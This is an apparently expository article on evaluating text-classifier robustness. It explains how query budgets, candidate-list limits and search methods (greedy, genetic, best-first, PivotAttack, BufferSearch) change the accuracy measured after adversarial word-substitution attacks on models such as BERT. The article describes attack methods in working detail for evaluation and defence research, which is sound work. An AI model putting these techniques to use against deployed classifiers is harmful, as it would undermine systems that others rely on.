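Attacks that sound alike can have different limits. A faster genetic attack in TextAttack runs for up to 40 rounds instead of 20. OpenAttack, another library of attacks on text classifiers, has its own version of the genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues. Its default population is 20 texts instead of the 60 in TextAttack's version, so each round processes a third as many. Two evaluators could both report running this attack with no query limit, even though one processed about three times as many texts per round as the other.

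Some of these limits, such as the similarity threshold, the candidate list and the maximum share of changed words, define the search space. If no valid rewrite fools the model, it is robust to that attack, and the only remaining question is whether the limits were sensible. Other limits, such as the number of rounds and the population size, stop the search early, much as a query budget does, so an evaluator who reports a budget should report them too.

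Both kinds can end an attack long before a query budget would. Under the 20% rule, a greedy attack on the five-word review may change only one word. It runs out of permitted rewrites after 1 + 5 + 4 = 10 queries, so a budget of 15 and an infinite budget give the same result. For very long inputs, TextAttack can optionally restrict the greedy attack to a set number of words at the start of the text. The attack then leaves the remaining words unchanged, however many queries it has left.

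Lv and colleagues' attack shortens its candidate lists as it processes more texts. It records how much each replacement lowered the model's confidence in earlier texts. When a word comes up again in a text with the same label, the attack sorts the word's recorded candidates by their average effect and takes the one at a preset rank as a benchmark. It keeps only the candidates that are significantly more damaging than the benchmark in a statistical test.

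If the preset rank is halfway down the list, the replacement stage uses at most half as many queries, and the five-word review takes no more than 16. Exhaustion then means only that the attack has tried every candidate on the shortened list, and some of the dropped candidates might have worked. The test also drops a candidate unless the evidence for it is clear, so a word with few earlier appearances could lose most of its candidates. The table grows from text to text, so shuffling the test set could change which texts survive.

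### How software enforces a budget

According to TextAttack's *Goal Functions API Reference*, the query budget is infinite unless the user sets one. The component that sends texts to the victim model also tracks the budget. Each time it returns results, it reports whether the search is over because the budget has run out, and the search method has to act on that signal. If the budget runs out during PWWS ranking, for example, TextAttack gives every untested word a score of zero.

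The library also stores up to about a million of the model's answers, so it does not have to rerun the model on a text it has already seen. It clears this store after each attacked text. A real attacker could store past answers just as easily, so it is reasonable to leave repeats out of the query count. But doing so can change the counts a lot for population methods, which often return to the same texts. Before comparing query counts from two tools, an evaluator should check whether both count stored answers.

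The order of the candidates also matters when there is a budget. TextAttack sorts the rewritten texts alphabetically so that repeated runs behave the same way. If the budget runs out partway through a word's list, the attack has tried only the candidates that come first alphabetically, which may not be the most promising. For example, if the candidates for "overlong" are "endless", "extended", "lengthy" and "prolonged", an attack with a budget of 15 queries tries only "endless".

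*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) enforces the budget from outside the attack. The benchmark covers image-classifier attacks that use the model's gradients, which show how each small change to the input would affect the output. To compare 102 implementations from different libraries without altering their code, it wraps the victim model in a program that counts every use of the model. Once an attack reaches its limit, the wrapper returns the correct label for every further input and sets the gradients to zero. The attack keeps running without an error but cannot make any more progress. The wrapper also saves the best adversarial example found so far, since some attacks return their last attempt even when an earlier one was better.

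Cinà and colleagues explain that limiting the number of rounds would not have been enough, because some attacks use the model twice per round, while others restart several times or tune their own settings along the way. The differences are even larger with text. For the five-word review, one round of the genetic algorithm takes up to 240 queries and one round of particle swarm optimisation takes up to about 1,200, so limiting both to 20 rounds allows the second method about five times as many queries.

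A similar wrapper would work for text classifiers, but an attack that gets no signal when its budget runs out will carry on to its normal end. A greedy attack would go through its remaining candidates, receive the correct label each time and stop as though it had exhausted them. The evaluator would have to use the wrapper's query count, not the attack's own log, to find out on which texts the budget had cut the attack short.

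## How the query budget changes the measured accuracy

An evaluator can usually measure post-attack accuracy at several query budgets with a single run. The evaluator runs the attack with no cap and records the query at which each text's label first becomes wrong. A text whose label first becomes wrong at query 80 counts as correct under any budget below 80 and as incorrect under any budget of 80 or more.

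### Reading every budget from one run

Suppose there are N test texts, the model labels C of them correctly before the attack, and the attack flips F(B) of those within its first B queries. Then:

post-attack accuracy at budget B = (C − F(B)) / N

For example, suppose the model labels nine of ten texts correctly. A greedy attack with no query cap flips seven of the nine, at queries 12, 30, 45, 80, 150, 400 and 900. It runs out of candidates on the other two, after 350 and 1,100 queries.

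| Query budget per text | Texts flipped | Post-attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 0 | 90% |
| 12–29 | 1 | 80% |
| 30–44 | 2 | 70% |
| 45–79 | 3 | 60% |
| 80–149 | 4 | 50% |
| 150–399 | 5 | 40% |
| 400–899 | 6 | 30% |
| 900 or more | 7 | 20% |

With the same model, attack and texts, post-attack accuracy is 60% at a budget of 50 queries, 30% at 500 and 20% with no limit.

Post-attack accuracy cannot rise as the query budget grows. A larger budget lets an attack run longer but does not change its earlier queries, so an attack that succeeds on a text within 50 queries also succeeds with a budget of 500. Accuracy measured with a query cap is therefore an upper bound on the accuracy under the same attack with no cap.

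The evaluator should also record the query count at which each failed attack stopped. At a budget of 500 queries, three texts survive, but the attack has run out of candidates on only one of them. The cap stopped it on the other two. The curve is flat beyond 1,100 queries because by then the attack has either succeeded or run out of candidates on every text.

The uncapped run takes 3,067 queries on the nine texts. Separate runs at budgets of 50 and 500 would take another 2,454 queries to produce two numbers already in the log. Separate runs can also introduce small inconsistencies. In *BinarySelect to Improve Accessibility of Black-Box Attack Research*, Ghosh and Rusert (2025) limited how many characters an attack could change in 872 film-review sentences. Accuracy after the standard attack was 22.8% with a limit of 50 characters and 22.9% with no limit. The difference is one sentence, but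 removing the limit should never raise accuracy, so something else must have varied between the runs.

The log should record the number of the query that first produced a wrong label, since the attack may continue after that query. In the pseudocode of Lv and colleagues, the attack tests every candidate for a word and then picks the successful one that keeps the text closest in meaning to the original. If the third of 50 candidates is the first to flip the label, the attack's total is 47 queries higher than the count at the first wrong label.

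Papers often publish only an average query count, which is a poor guide to how accuracy changes with the budget. The seven successful attacks in the example took 231 queries on average, but at a budget of 231 the post-attack accuracy is 40%, twice the unlimited figure. The average does limit how far accuracy under a capped budget can be from the unlimited figure. If successful attacks average m queries, at most m / B of them can have taken more than B queries. With an average of 231 and a budget of 1,000, that is at most 23.1% of the seven attacks, or one text. A reader could therefore conclude from the average and the unlimited result alone that accuracy at 1,000 queries is at most 30%.

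### When one run is not enough

This shortcut works only if the attack's first B queries are the same with and without a cap, so it doesn't work for an attack that plans around its budget.

*PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents a label-only attack that first looks for "pivot words", which keep the model's label stable as long as they stay in the text. It tests candidate words by masking the others at random and counting how often the label stays the same. In the phrase "shaping one great character interaction throughline", keeping "great" and "character" was enough to preserve the label most of the time. The attack then tries to replace the pivot words.

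The attack may use up to 80% of its query budget to find pivot words, which is 80 queries with a budget of 100 and 400 with a budget of 500. If an evaluator ran it with a budget of 500 and used the first 100 queries to estimate accuracy for a budget of 100, the attack might not have tried any replacements by then, and the estimate would be too high.

The budget also affects how many words the attack may change. Up to a fixed maximum, the rule is:

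largest share of words changed = base share + queries left / number of words

The base share is 10%. For a review of 133 words, the average length in Liang and colleagues' Yelp data, the limit is about 25% with 20 queries left and about 14% with five left. The attack may therefore accept a rewrite under one budget and reject the same rewrite under another. When Liang and colleagues fixed the limit at 10%, the attack's success rate against an LSTM network on Yelp fell from 16.8% to 14.4%.

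With an attack like this, a larger budget could even leave more texts correctly classified. In their separate tests of the attack's components, the full attack had a success rate on Yelp of 16.8% with 100 queries and 15.2% with 300. However, they do not name the victim model in the 300-query test, and chance could explain this difference. To get a reliable curve for such an attack, an evaluator has to run it separately at each budget. Liang and colleagues did this at six budgets from 50 to 500 queries. Against a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 language model on short film reviews, PivotAttack had the highest success rate of the label-only attacks they compared, and its lead tended to grow with the budget.

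Randomized attacks cause a milder problem. If the attack behaves the same way whatever its budget, a truncated log is a fair sample of what a capped run might have done, but another run would give a different curve. The evaluator can average the curves from several runs. Fixing the random seed would make a capped run repeat the uncapped one exactly up to the cap, but it would hide how much the results vary between runs.

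BufferSearch, the attack by Lv and colleagues, uses records from its attacks on earlier texts to shorten its candidate lists. A query cap cuts some of those earlier attacks short, leaving fewer records for later texts, so BufferSearch may keep different candidates. The resulting error is probably small once the attack has processed enough texts. When Lv and colleagues collected records from between 1,000 and 10,000 texts, the larger collections improved the attack only slightly.

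### Cheap methods lead at small budgets

Yoo and colleagues compared search methods at budgets of up to 20,000 queries per text on Yelp reviews, and up to 3,000 on short film reviews and textual entailment. On both kinds of review, greedy attacks that rank the words first reached fairly high success rates with few queries, but plain greedy search and beam search overtook them at larger budgets. The genetic algorithm and particle swarm optimisation lagged behind.

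The ranked attack leads early because it starts combining changes sooner. Suppose a review has 100 replaceable words with four candidates each. After 401 queries, plain greedy search has tested every single-word change and can keep the best one. The ranked attack has used 101 queries on the original text and the ranking, and the other 300 on replacing 75 words one after another. If the label flips only after several changes, the ranked attack will usually flip it first. Plain greedy search is slower but chooses each change in light of the previous ones, so with enough queries it can flip the label on texts where the ranked attack fails.

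Ranking words also uses queries. Yoo and colleagues found that at the smallest budgets, replacing words in random order worked better than ranking them by deletion first, because it can start replacing words immediately. Ranking by deletion was better at all larger budgets. Textual entailment was an exception to random order's early lead, because ranking is not worth the queries on such short texts.

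Ghosh and Rusert designed BinarySelect to use fewer queries. It removes each half of the text in turn and checks which removal lowers the model's confidence more. It then splits that half and repeats the test until one word remains. In a text of 128 words, it finds its first word in 14 queries, while deleting words one at a time takes 128. It stores the scores of the pieces it tests, so later words usually take fewer queries than the first.

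They compared the two ways of selecting words in an attack that takes its replacements from WordNet. In their main tests, the attack could change at most 15 words. Like a query budget, this limit ends attacks early.

| Test | Most words changed | One word at a time: accuracy (queries) | BinarySelect: accuracy (queries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, BERT | 15 | 47.2% (222) | 52.6% (150) |
| AG News, BERT | 15 | 62.6% (125) | 64.4% (127) |
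| IMDB, DistilBERT | 15 | 37.2% (305) | 58.2% (156) |
| IMDB, DistilBERT | No limit | 3.4% (407) | 3.8% (526) |

With the 15-word limit, BinarySelect uses roughly half as many queries on IMDB as the standard method but leaves accuracy 21 points higher. Without the limit, it reaches almost the same accuracy as the standard method but needs more queries. The classifier mislabels some texts only after many changes, and by then BinarySelect has scored most of the words as well as the larger pieces that contain them. In the worst case, according to Ghosh and Rusert's formula, it needs almost twice as many queries as there are words.

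These averages do not show which method is better at a given budget. IMDB reviews average 215 words, so with a cap of 150 queries the standard method would still be ranking the words of a typical review. BinarySelect needed about 17 queries to find its first word in these reviews, so it would probably be well ahead at that budget. A plot of accuracy against budget for both methods would show which is better at each budget.

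Ghosh and Rusert also calculated what would happen if the attacker knew in advance how many words each text needed changed. Using BinarySelect on texts that need up to 30 changes and the standard method on the rest would reduce accuracy to 3.4% with an average of 341 queries. A real attacker does not know how many changes a text needs. When Ghosh and Rusert used the model's initial confidence as a guide instead, the average was at least 419 queries, slightly more than the standard method needed on its own.

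### Why some searches level off

In *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*, Ivgi and Berant (2021) measured how attack success rates grow with the query budget on IMDB and BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. All attacks used the same synonyms and could change at most 10% of the words.

The paper's own attack uses best-first search. It keeps a list of the texts it has tested and always continues from the one for which the model has the lowest confidence in the correct label. If a line of changes stops helping, the attack can return to an earlier text. In the paper's example, a film review, the best first change lowers the model's confidence to 60% and the second-best lowers it to 65%. Only the second-best change leads to a rewrite that the model misclassifies, so a greedy search, which commits to the best first change, never finds that rewrite.

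Best-first search had the highest success rate after a few hundred queries. TextFooler did well at first but then levelled off, and random sampling fell behind after a good start. The table gives the post-attack accuracy of ordinarily trained models when attacks have a budget of 2,000 queries. Ivgi and Berant report the genetic attack only at this budget, so it is unclear whether its success rate was still rising.

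| Attack | IMDB | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 93.4% | 84.5% |
| Random sampling | 73.1% | 62.1% |
| TextFooler | 70.2% | 67.7% |
| Genetic algorithm | 54.1% | 52.0% |
| Best-first search | 49.9% | 50.2% |

TextFooler probably levelled off because it ran out of candidates. An average IMDB review in these tests has 242 words, of which about 97 are replaceable, with 3.6 synonyms each. For a review of that length, TextFooler needs 243 queries to score the original text and rank its words, and at most about 350 to try replacements, or about 590 in total. The 10% limit on changed words would often stop it sooner. A budget beyond that makes no difference, even though best-first search shows that many of the surviving texts have a harmful rewrite.

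Random sampling has no such stopping point, but it doesn't use failed attempts to guide later ones. If a share h of a text's permitted rewrites would fool the model, the chance that the text survives B independent random draws is (1 − h)^B. When 1% of the rewrites would fool the model, only about 13% of such texts survive 200 queries. When one in 10,000 would, about 82% survive 2,000. The model therefore misclassifies the easy texts early, and accuracy then falls very slowly. Even so, random sampling lowered accuracy on BoolQ more than TextFooler did.

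Plain greedy search did badly in these tests, though it eventually overtook the ranked attacks in those of Yoo and colleagues. The query budget probably explains the difference. With about 350 possible changes to test in each round, 2,000 queries allow only five or six rounds on an average IMDB review, while the rules allow about 25 words to change. Ivgi and Berant's attack needs about 100 queries per round instead of 350, because it first masks each word to choose a position and then tests synonyms only for that word.

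Even best-first search performs differently depending on how it uses its query budget. When Ivgi and Berant made it continue from the two most promising texts at each step instead of one, it did worse at all budgets up to 2,000 queries. They suggest that the wider search might do better with a larger budget.

Lv and colleagues tested their attack with no query limit and with several query limits. The table shows BERT's accuracy under the unlimited attack on 1,000 texts from each data set, with the average number of queries in brackets.

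| Data set | Before attack | TextFooler | PWWS | BufferSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 90.4% | 9.5% (145) | 18.5% (285) | 10.5% (86) |
| Yelp | 97.0% | 0.6% (502) | 7.8% (1,812) | 1.9% (347) |
| IMDB | 90.9% | 11.2% (694) | 13.5% (3,241) | 11.7% (502) |

With unlimited queries, TextFooler does at least as well as BufferSearch in all nine tests, which also cover two older types of network, though the differences are small. BufferSearch does better when queries are scarce. The limited tests used six caps, from 30 to 750 queries on short film reviews and from 100 to 2,500 on the two sets of longer reviews. At the lowest caps, BufferSearch changed the model's prediction on several times as many texts as the other two attacks.

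Lv and colleagues say the success rates of all three attacks converge as the query cap rises. That fits TextFooler and BufferSearch well, but with no cap, PWWS still leaves 18.5% accuracy on short film reviews, about twice as much as TextFooler, so accuracy under PWWS evidently levels off at a higher value.

### How a small budget can flatter a defence

A defence can make attacks slower without preventing many of them. In the ten-text example, suppose a defence makes every successful attack take four times as many queries. The seven texts now flip at queries 48, 120, 180, 320, 600, 1,600 and 3,600. Accuracy rises from 60% to 80% at a budget of 50 and from 30% to 50% at a budget of 500, but stays at 20% with no limit.

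Tamber and colleagues found a similar effect in models that retrieve passages for a search query. The attack made small edits to an irrelevant passage, such as swapping characters or duplicating words, and succeeded if the passage then ranked first. They compared an ordinary model with one trained heavily against such edits, using two sizes of search. The smaller search ran for up to 128 steps, keeping eight versions of the passage at a time and testing eight variants of each, so it could test about 8,200 texts per passage. The larger ran for up to 512 steps with 16 versions and 16 variants of each, so it could test about 131,000.

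| Model | Attack success, smaller search | Attack success, larger search |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.2% | 99.7% |
| Adversarial training | 9.3% | 78.0% |

The training seems to prevent about seven in eight of the attacks that would otherwise succeed with the smaller search, but only about one in five with the larger one. The percentages match a total of 291 attacked passages, so the larger search raised the number of successful attacks on the trained model from 27 to 227.

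The larger search ran for more steps and kept more versions of the text at each one. The extra steps also allowed more edits, so it could reach texts that the smaller search could not. In one example, a passage about trees ranked first for a query about caffeine only after 407 edits, by which point much of it was gibberish. The rise in success therefore comes partly from looser limits on the text, not only from the extra queries.

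The training still had an effect. With the larger search, the average attack took about 63 steps against the ordinary model and 263 against the trained one, counting each failed attack as 512 steps. Tamber and colleagues therefore report the number of steps next to the success rate. Both figures are useful because the success rate at one budget does not distinguish a defence that stops attacks from one that delays them.

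Post-attack accuracy at a very small budget can also make an undefended model look robust. In Liang and colleagues' tests with a budget of 100 queries, PivotAttack flipped 9.7% of the labels of a BERT model with 96.5% accuracy on Yelp, which implies a post-attack accuracy of about 87%. In Lv and colleagues' tests with no query limit, TextFooler reduced a BERT model's accuracy on Yelp to 0.6%. The attacks also differ in their access to the model, since TextFooler uses confidence scores and PivotAttack uses only labels. But TextFooler would also look ineffective with a budget of 100, because that is too few queries to rank the words in a 133-word review.

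### Candidate lists and the level where the curve flattens

Longer candidate lists usually lower the accuracy at which a greedy attack's curve flattens, because the attack has more chances to change the model's prediction before it runs out of candidates. They also take more queries to work through, so the curve flattens later.

Li, Xu and colleagues measured how the maximum number of candidate substitutes per word affected BERT's accuracy under five greedy attacks, including TextFooler, PWWS and BERT-Attack. They kept the other limits fixed. Accuracy fell as the maximum rose, but by less each time, and changed little beyond 50 candidates. They settled on a maximum of 50 for both AG News and IMDB.

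Candidates far down the list probably add little because many are poor substitutes that the similarity filter is likely to reject. The result therefore depends on the filter and the word source, so an evaluator who changes either should repeat the test. It also applies only to greedy attacks.

At a small query budget, longer lists of candidate replacements can make an attack weaker. With 200 queries and a 40-word text, a ranked greedy attack has 159 queries left after scoring the original and ranking the words. That is enough to try every candidate for 15 words if each word has ten candidates, but for only three words if each has 50. The longer lists may contain better replacements, but the attack can combine only a few of them before it runs out of queries.

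Li, Xu and colleagues also set a query cap of 50 times the number of words in the text, which comes to 2,200 queries for an average AG News item of 44 words. TextFooler could hardly have reached that cap, because they allowed at most 30% of the words in a news item to change, or 13 out of 44. Testing 50 candidates for each of those words takes 650 queries, and the original text and ranking take another 45, for a total of less than a third of the cap. On IMDB, where at most 10% of the words could change, TextFooler needs an even smaller share of the cap. The 19.1% accuracy they report for undefended BERT on AG News under TextFooler is therefore close to what the attack would leave with unlimited queries and the same word limit.

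The query cap did affect other attacks. Li, Xu and colleagues also tried a genetic algorithm and particle swarm optimisation, but found that both performed poorly under the cap and left them out of the benchmark. A cap that is practically unlimited for one search method can therefore restrict another.

The other rules matter as much as the list length. Under Ivgi and Berant's strict limits, a sentence from SST-2, a set of short film-review excerpts, has only about 28 permitted rewrites on average. Even a small query budget would cover every rewrite of most of these sentences, and accuracy under their combined attacks fell only from 91.9% to 80.5%. When they ran TextFooler and their own attack with a larger synonym dictionary, a looser filter and no limit on changed words or queries, both attacks succeeded almost every time. They relaxed all these limits at once, so it is unclear how much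 of the increase in success came from the extra queries.

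## Whether an unlimited budget finds the lowest accuracy

Some researchers remove the query cap to test a model under the hardest conditions it could face. Gupta, Blum and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite*, built a program that rewrites each incoming text to undo an attacker's changes before classification. They point out that smaller budgets leave post-attack accuracy higher and that the field has no agreed protocol. They therefore set no limit, "resulting in the most challenging conditions for the defense methods". Tamber and colleagues similarly warn that small budgets "can lead to a false sense of robustness".

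There are strong reasons to use an unlimited query budget. Raising the query limit can lower the measured accuracy but never raise it. With no limit, nobody can pick a budget that makes a defence look better. A model that keeps 60% accuracy against an attack with unlimited queries will also keep at least 60% against the same attack with whatever query budget a real attacker has.

This holds for a single attack, leaving aside attacks that plan around their budget and models that answer at random, but the result isn't necessarily the lowest accuracy the model can have. Gupta and colleagues used TextFooler, PWWS, TextBugger, the misspelling attack of Gao and colleagues, and BAE, which takes its words from a masked language model. All five are ranked greedy attacks, so removing the cap only lets them reach the end of their candidate lists.

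### An upper bound

If an attack succeeds on a text, the text certainly has a harmful rewrite. If the attack fails, the text may still have one that the attack missed. Ivgi and Berant therefore treat accuracy under attack as an upper bound on true robust accuracy, the share of texts that the model labels correctly in every version the rules allow:

true robust accuracy ≤ post-attack accuracy with no cap ≤ post-attack accuracy with a cap

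Accuracy after an attack with an unlimited budget equals the lowest possible accuracy only if the attack finds a harmful rewrite of every text that has one. Lv and colleagues tested an older type of network that labelled 89.2% of IMDB reviews correctly before the attack and none after any of three uncapped attacks. Accuracy cannot fall below zero, so the unlimited budget did find the lowest figure in that case. When a model keeps 40% or 70% of its accuracy, the result alone doesn't show how much of that a better search would remove.

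The bound also assumes that successful rewrites keep the meaning of the text, since rewrites that change it can push measured accuracy below true robust accuracy. True robust accuracy depends on which rewrites the rules allow. Adding words to the candidate lists can lower it but never raise it, so a model's lowest accuracy is defined only for a given search space.

### How large the search space is

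The formula (T + 1)^W − 1 assumes that all W words have the same number of candidates. If word 1 has T₁ candidates, word 2 has T₂ and so on, the number of altered texts is:

(T₁ + 1) × (T₂ + 1) × … × (T_W + 1) − 1

The 1 added to each factor counts the option of keeping the original word, and the 1 subtracted at the end removes the unaltered text. Many attacks also limit how many words may change. With at most D changes and T candidates per word, the number of altered texts is the sum of C(W, k) × T^k for k from 1 to D, where C(W, k) is the number of ways to choose k words out of W.

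The five-word review from earlier has four candidates per word. That gives 20 altered texts if one word may change, 180 if up to two may, 820 if up to three may, 2,100 if up to four may, and 3,124 with no limit on changes. The greedy attack finishes its 26 queries after testing 20 of those 3,124 texts.

Ivgi and Berant estimate that an average SST-2 sentence has about 28 versions and an average IMDB review has 2 × 10^64. Their estimates match the formula with no limit on changed words, but their attacks could change only 10% of the words, rounded up. That limit allows one changed word in a nine-word SST-2 sentence, which leaves six or seven rewrites, and 25 in an average IMDB review, which leaves about 10^37. Testing all the rewrites of that review at a million queries per second would take more than ten trillion times the age of the universe. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*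 (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) lets every word change and reports a median of 10^31 versions per IMDB review and a maximum of 10^271.

Testing a random sample of a text's rewrites can miss the ones that fool the model. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, drew 5,000 random rewrites of each text, with up to a quarter of the words changed. For about 91% of IMDB reviews, BERT labelled more than 90% of the random rewrites correctly. Yet a directed search fooled it on 89.9% of the reviews attacked. Even if BERT labelled all 5,000 random rewrites of a review correctly, an evaluator could be 95% confident only that it would mislabel fewer than about 0.06% of all the review's rewrites. If the review had 10^37 rewrites, BERT could still mislabel more than 10^33 of them.

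### Why an exhausted search can miss a flip

Greedy search goes wrong when two substitutions have more effect together than either has alone. Suppose "dry" and "deadpan" often appeared together in praise of comedies in the model's training data. The table shows the model's confidence in "negative" for four versions of the five-word review ("Dull plot, wooden acting, overlong").

| | "Stiff" acting | "Deadpan" acting |
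|---|---|---|
| "Flat" plot | 70% | 74% |
| "Dry" plot | 75% | 45% |

When the attack replaces only "dull", "flat" lowers the confidence to 80% and "dry" lowers it to 83%, so the attack keeps "flat". It then keeps "stiff" and ends at 55% with the label unchanged. Using "dry" with "deadpan" would have flipped the label, but the attack never tests that pair and would not do so even with a million queries left.

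The film review in Ivgi and Berant's example has the same structure. Best-first search finds the changes that flip the model's prediction there because it can go back to the change that ranked second at the first step.

Best-first search stops without success only after testing every permitted rewrite, so exhausting its candidates would prove that the model is robust on that text. The search gets there quickly on a short sentence, but on an IMDB review it would have to test those 10^37 rewrites, so in practice something else always stops it first. Without a query cap, best-first search may therefore never finish, whereas TextFooler finishes early without testing every permitted rewrite.

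### Search methods compared without a cap

Yoo and colleagues ran several search methods on the same BERT models with no query limit, though the two population methods had a fixed number of rounds. The table shows attack success rates. Within each column, every method had the same candidate words and constraints, so differences come from the search alone.

| Search method | Yelp, embedding neighbours | Yelp, HowNet | Short film reviews, embedding neighbours | Textual entailment, embedding neighbours |
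|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, random word order | 29.9% | 72.3% | 17.6% | 18.3% |
| Greedy, ranked by deletion | 33.7% | 91.9% | 17.0% | 18.5% |
| Greedy, PWWS ranking | 35.3% | 95.1% | 21.0% | 19.8% |
| Genetic algorithm | 37.6% | 89.3% | 21.8% | 20.0% |
| Greedy, no ranking | 39.5% | 93.2% | 20.6% | 19.8% |
| Beam search, width 8 | 42.7% | 95.6% | 21.8% | 20.1% |
| Particle swarm | 47.2% | 96.6% | 21.8% | 20.1% |

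In the first column, the weakest method fails on 70.1% of the attacked texts and the strongest fails on 52.8%. Two evaluators using the same model and word lists could both report a result "with an unlimited budget" and differ by 17 points.

On short film reviews, by contrast, beam search, the genetic algorithm and particle swarm optimisation all reach 21.8% accuracy, although they work in different ways. They have probably found nearly every text that has a harmful rewrite. Agreement like this suggests that a search is close to the true figure, and the evidence is stronger if the methods also flip the same texts.

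A method that uses more queries is not necessarily stronger. On Yelp with embedding neighbours, the genetic algorithm used about six times as many queries per success as plain greedy search but flipped fewer labels. Yoo and colleagues found that the genetic algorithm used more queries than beam search of width 8 in 11 of 15 comparisons but had a higher success rate in only one.

They also suggest why greedy search does as well as it does. Attacks on models like BERT may be approximately "submodular", which means that each substitution adds less as the attack changes more words. If that held exactly, taking the best single change each time would come fairly close to the best combination. On the long Yelp reviews, though, particle swarm optimisation beat plain greedy search by almost eight points, so the error in this approximation can be sizeable.

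No method finds the lowest accuracy in every case. Yang and colleagues gave three attacks the same candidate replacements and let them change up to 25% of the words. Their own search keeps the most promising texts at each step, as beam search does, and looks ahead to choose which word to replace next.

| Attack success rate against BERT | TextFooler | Particle swarm | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
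| Short film reviews | 33.8% | 60.7% | 65.0% |
| IMDB | 71.4% | 87.1% | 89.9% |
| Textual entailment | 63.6% | 58.7% | 84.5% |

Particle swarm optimisation is much more effective than TextFooler on both kinds of review but less effective on textual entailment. An evaluator who chose between them by their results on reviews would use particle swarm optimisation for entailment too, where it fails on 41.3% of the attacked texts. Yang and colleagues' search fails on 15.5%.

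A larger budget can help an attack that still has rewrites to try. *TextHacker* (2022) compares its new label-only attack with the genetic algorithm and particle swarm optimisation on BERT and IMDB. Both older methods do poorly with up to 2,000 queries per text and then improve quickly, but they stay behind the new attack. Ivgi and Berant repeated their tests with budgets above 2,000. Random sampling and TextFooler had levelled off, while best-first search and the genetic algorithm kept finding more harmful rewrites, at a slowing rate. The order of the methods did not change, so Ivgi and Berant reasonably conclude that 2,000 queries are enough to compare attacks and defences. However, their curves imply that the accuracies they report at 2,000 queries are somewhat higher than a larger budget would give.

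### How the choice of attack changes the verdict on a defence

The error differs between models, so even a few points might matter. The table shows the IMDB accuracy of four BERT models that Ivgi and Berant trained in different ways. Each attack had 2,000 queries per text. In the last column, a text counts as correct only if the model classified it correctly under both TextFooler and best-first search.

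| Training | Random sampling | TextFooler | Genetic | Best-first | TextFooler and best-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.1% | 70.2% | 54.1% | 49.9% | 41.2% |
| Adds TextFooler's rewrites once | 67.7% | 77.5% | 56.7% | 52.5% | 49.0% |
| Adds the worst of 1,000 random rewrites at every step | 87.0% | 76.4% | 79.6% | 68.5% | 68.5% |
| Adds best-first rewrites at every step | 87.0% | 84.9% | 81.9% | 79.0% | 78.9% |

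The second and third models have about the same accuracy after TextFooler's attack, but best-first search leaves them 16 points apart. The second model was trained on TextFooler's rewrites, so it resists the changes that TextFooler tends to make and little else. Giving TextFooler a larger query budget would have done little to reveal this, because it needs only about 590 queries to finish an average review from this set.

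The measured benefit of the fourth training method depends just as heavily on the attack. Compared with ordinary training, it adds 14 points of accuracy under random sampling, 15 under TextFooler, 29 under best-first search and 38 under the last two combined. The weak attacks make a good defence look less useful than it is because they leave the undefended model's measured accuracy too high.

### Combining attacks text by text

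The last column shows the simplest way to tighten an upper bound. The evaluator runs several attacks on each text and counts the text as misclassified if any of them succeeds. The resulting accuracy cannot be higher than the lowest accuracy under a single attack, and it is often lower because the attacks fail on different texts.

The separate figures for each attack give only a range for the accuracy after both. The ordinary model labelled 93.4% of the reviews correctly before the attack. Best-first search flipped 43.5% of all reviews and TextFooler flipped 23.2%. If they had flipped entirely different reviews, 26.7% would have survived both. If best-first search had flipped every review that TextFooler did, 49.9% would have survived. The actual figure was 41.2%, so about 8.7% of all reviews were flipped by TextFooler but not by best-first search. These make up more than a third of TextFooler's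 successes.

That is surprising for a search that otherwise looks much weaker. The likely reason is that best-first search uses about 100 queries per step on these reviews, so with 2,000 queries it can replace at most about 20 words, and fewer if it goes back to an earlier text. TextFooler can replace all 25 permitted words within its 590 queries, and some reviews probably need that many changes.

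Adding a second attack does not always lower accuracy much. It lowers the fourth model's accuracy by only 0.1 points, and the ordinary model's accuracy on BoolQ from 50.2% to 50.0%.

Researchers have attacked image classifiers with combinations of attacks for years. The standard combination, AutoAttack, runs four fixed attacks in sequence. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adversarial Frontiers* that its output doesn't show how close it came to the worst case, so a high accuracy score may mean a strong defence or a weak attack. They ran a large pool of attacks and kept the smallest successful change found for each image. They call the resulting accuracy curve the "attack frontier" and measure how close combinations that use less computation come to it.

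To build those combinations, their program repeatedly gives more queries to whichever attack brings the largest improvement per query. They ran it with total budgets of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image, and each larger budget brought the result closer to the frontier. However, no single run gets more than 1,000 queries. Some get only 100 or 200 because further queries rarely improved their result, and the rest of the budget goes to other attacks and to restarts from random points. With 12,000 queries, the combination came at least as close to the frontier as AutoAttack did in 35 of 39 comparisons on defences that Scionis and colleagues had not used to build it.

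These attacks use the model's gradients, so their budgets do not carry over to black-box attacks on text, but dividing a budget among different attacks probably still helps. An evaluator with 12,000 queries per text will usually learn more from several different searches than from one greedy search that stops after 600. The frontier is only the best result from one pool of attacks, and a new attack could lower it.

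Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) show in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* how an image attack can stop benefiting from more queries. Projected gradient descent changes every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that increases the model's error, pulls the image back inside the permitted limits and repeats. If it returns to an image it has already tried, it will repeat the same loop forever. Their program detects this and stops, which gives exactly the same accuracy with up to 96% less computation. They also report that on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, this attack usually comes within 1% of the accuracy that a standard combination of attacks finds. A single attack can therefore be nearly enough, but the evaluator only knows this after running the others.

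### Testing every rewrite

When the search space is small, the evaluator can test all of it and get the true robust accuracy for that space. Ivgi and Berant's 80.5% for SST-2 is probably very close to the true figure, because their budget covered nearly every permitted rewrite.

Yang and colleagues extend this to longer texts by fixing the number of words that may change. A text of n words with at most v options per word has at most about C(n, r) × v^r versions with r changes. For a fixed r, this number grows as a power of the text length instead of exponentially, but still steeply. An average IMDB review with 97 replaceable words and 3.6 synonyms for each has about 350 rewrites with one change, 60,000 with two, 7 million with three and 580 million with four.

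They tested every rewrite of 200 randomly chosen texts from each data set. The table shows the share of texts for which no rewrite fooled the model.

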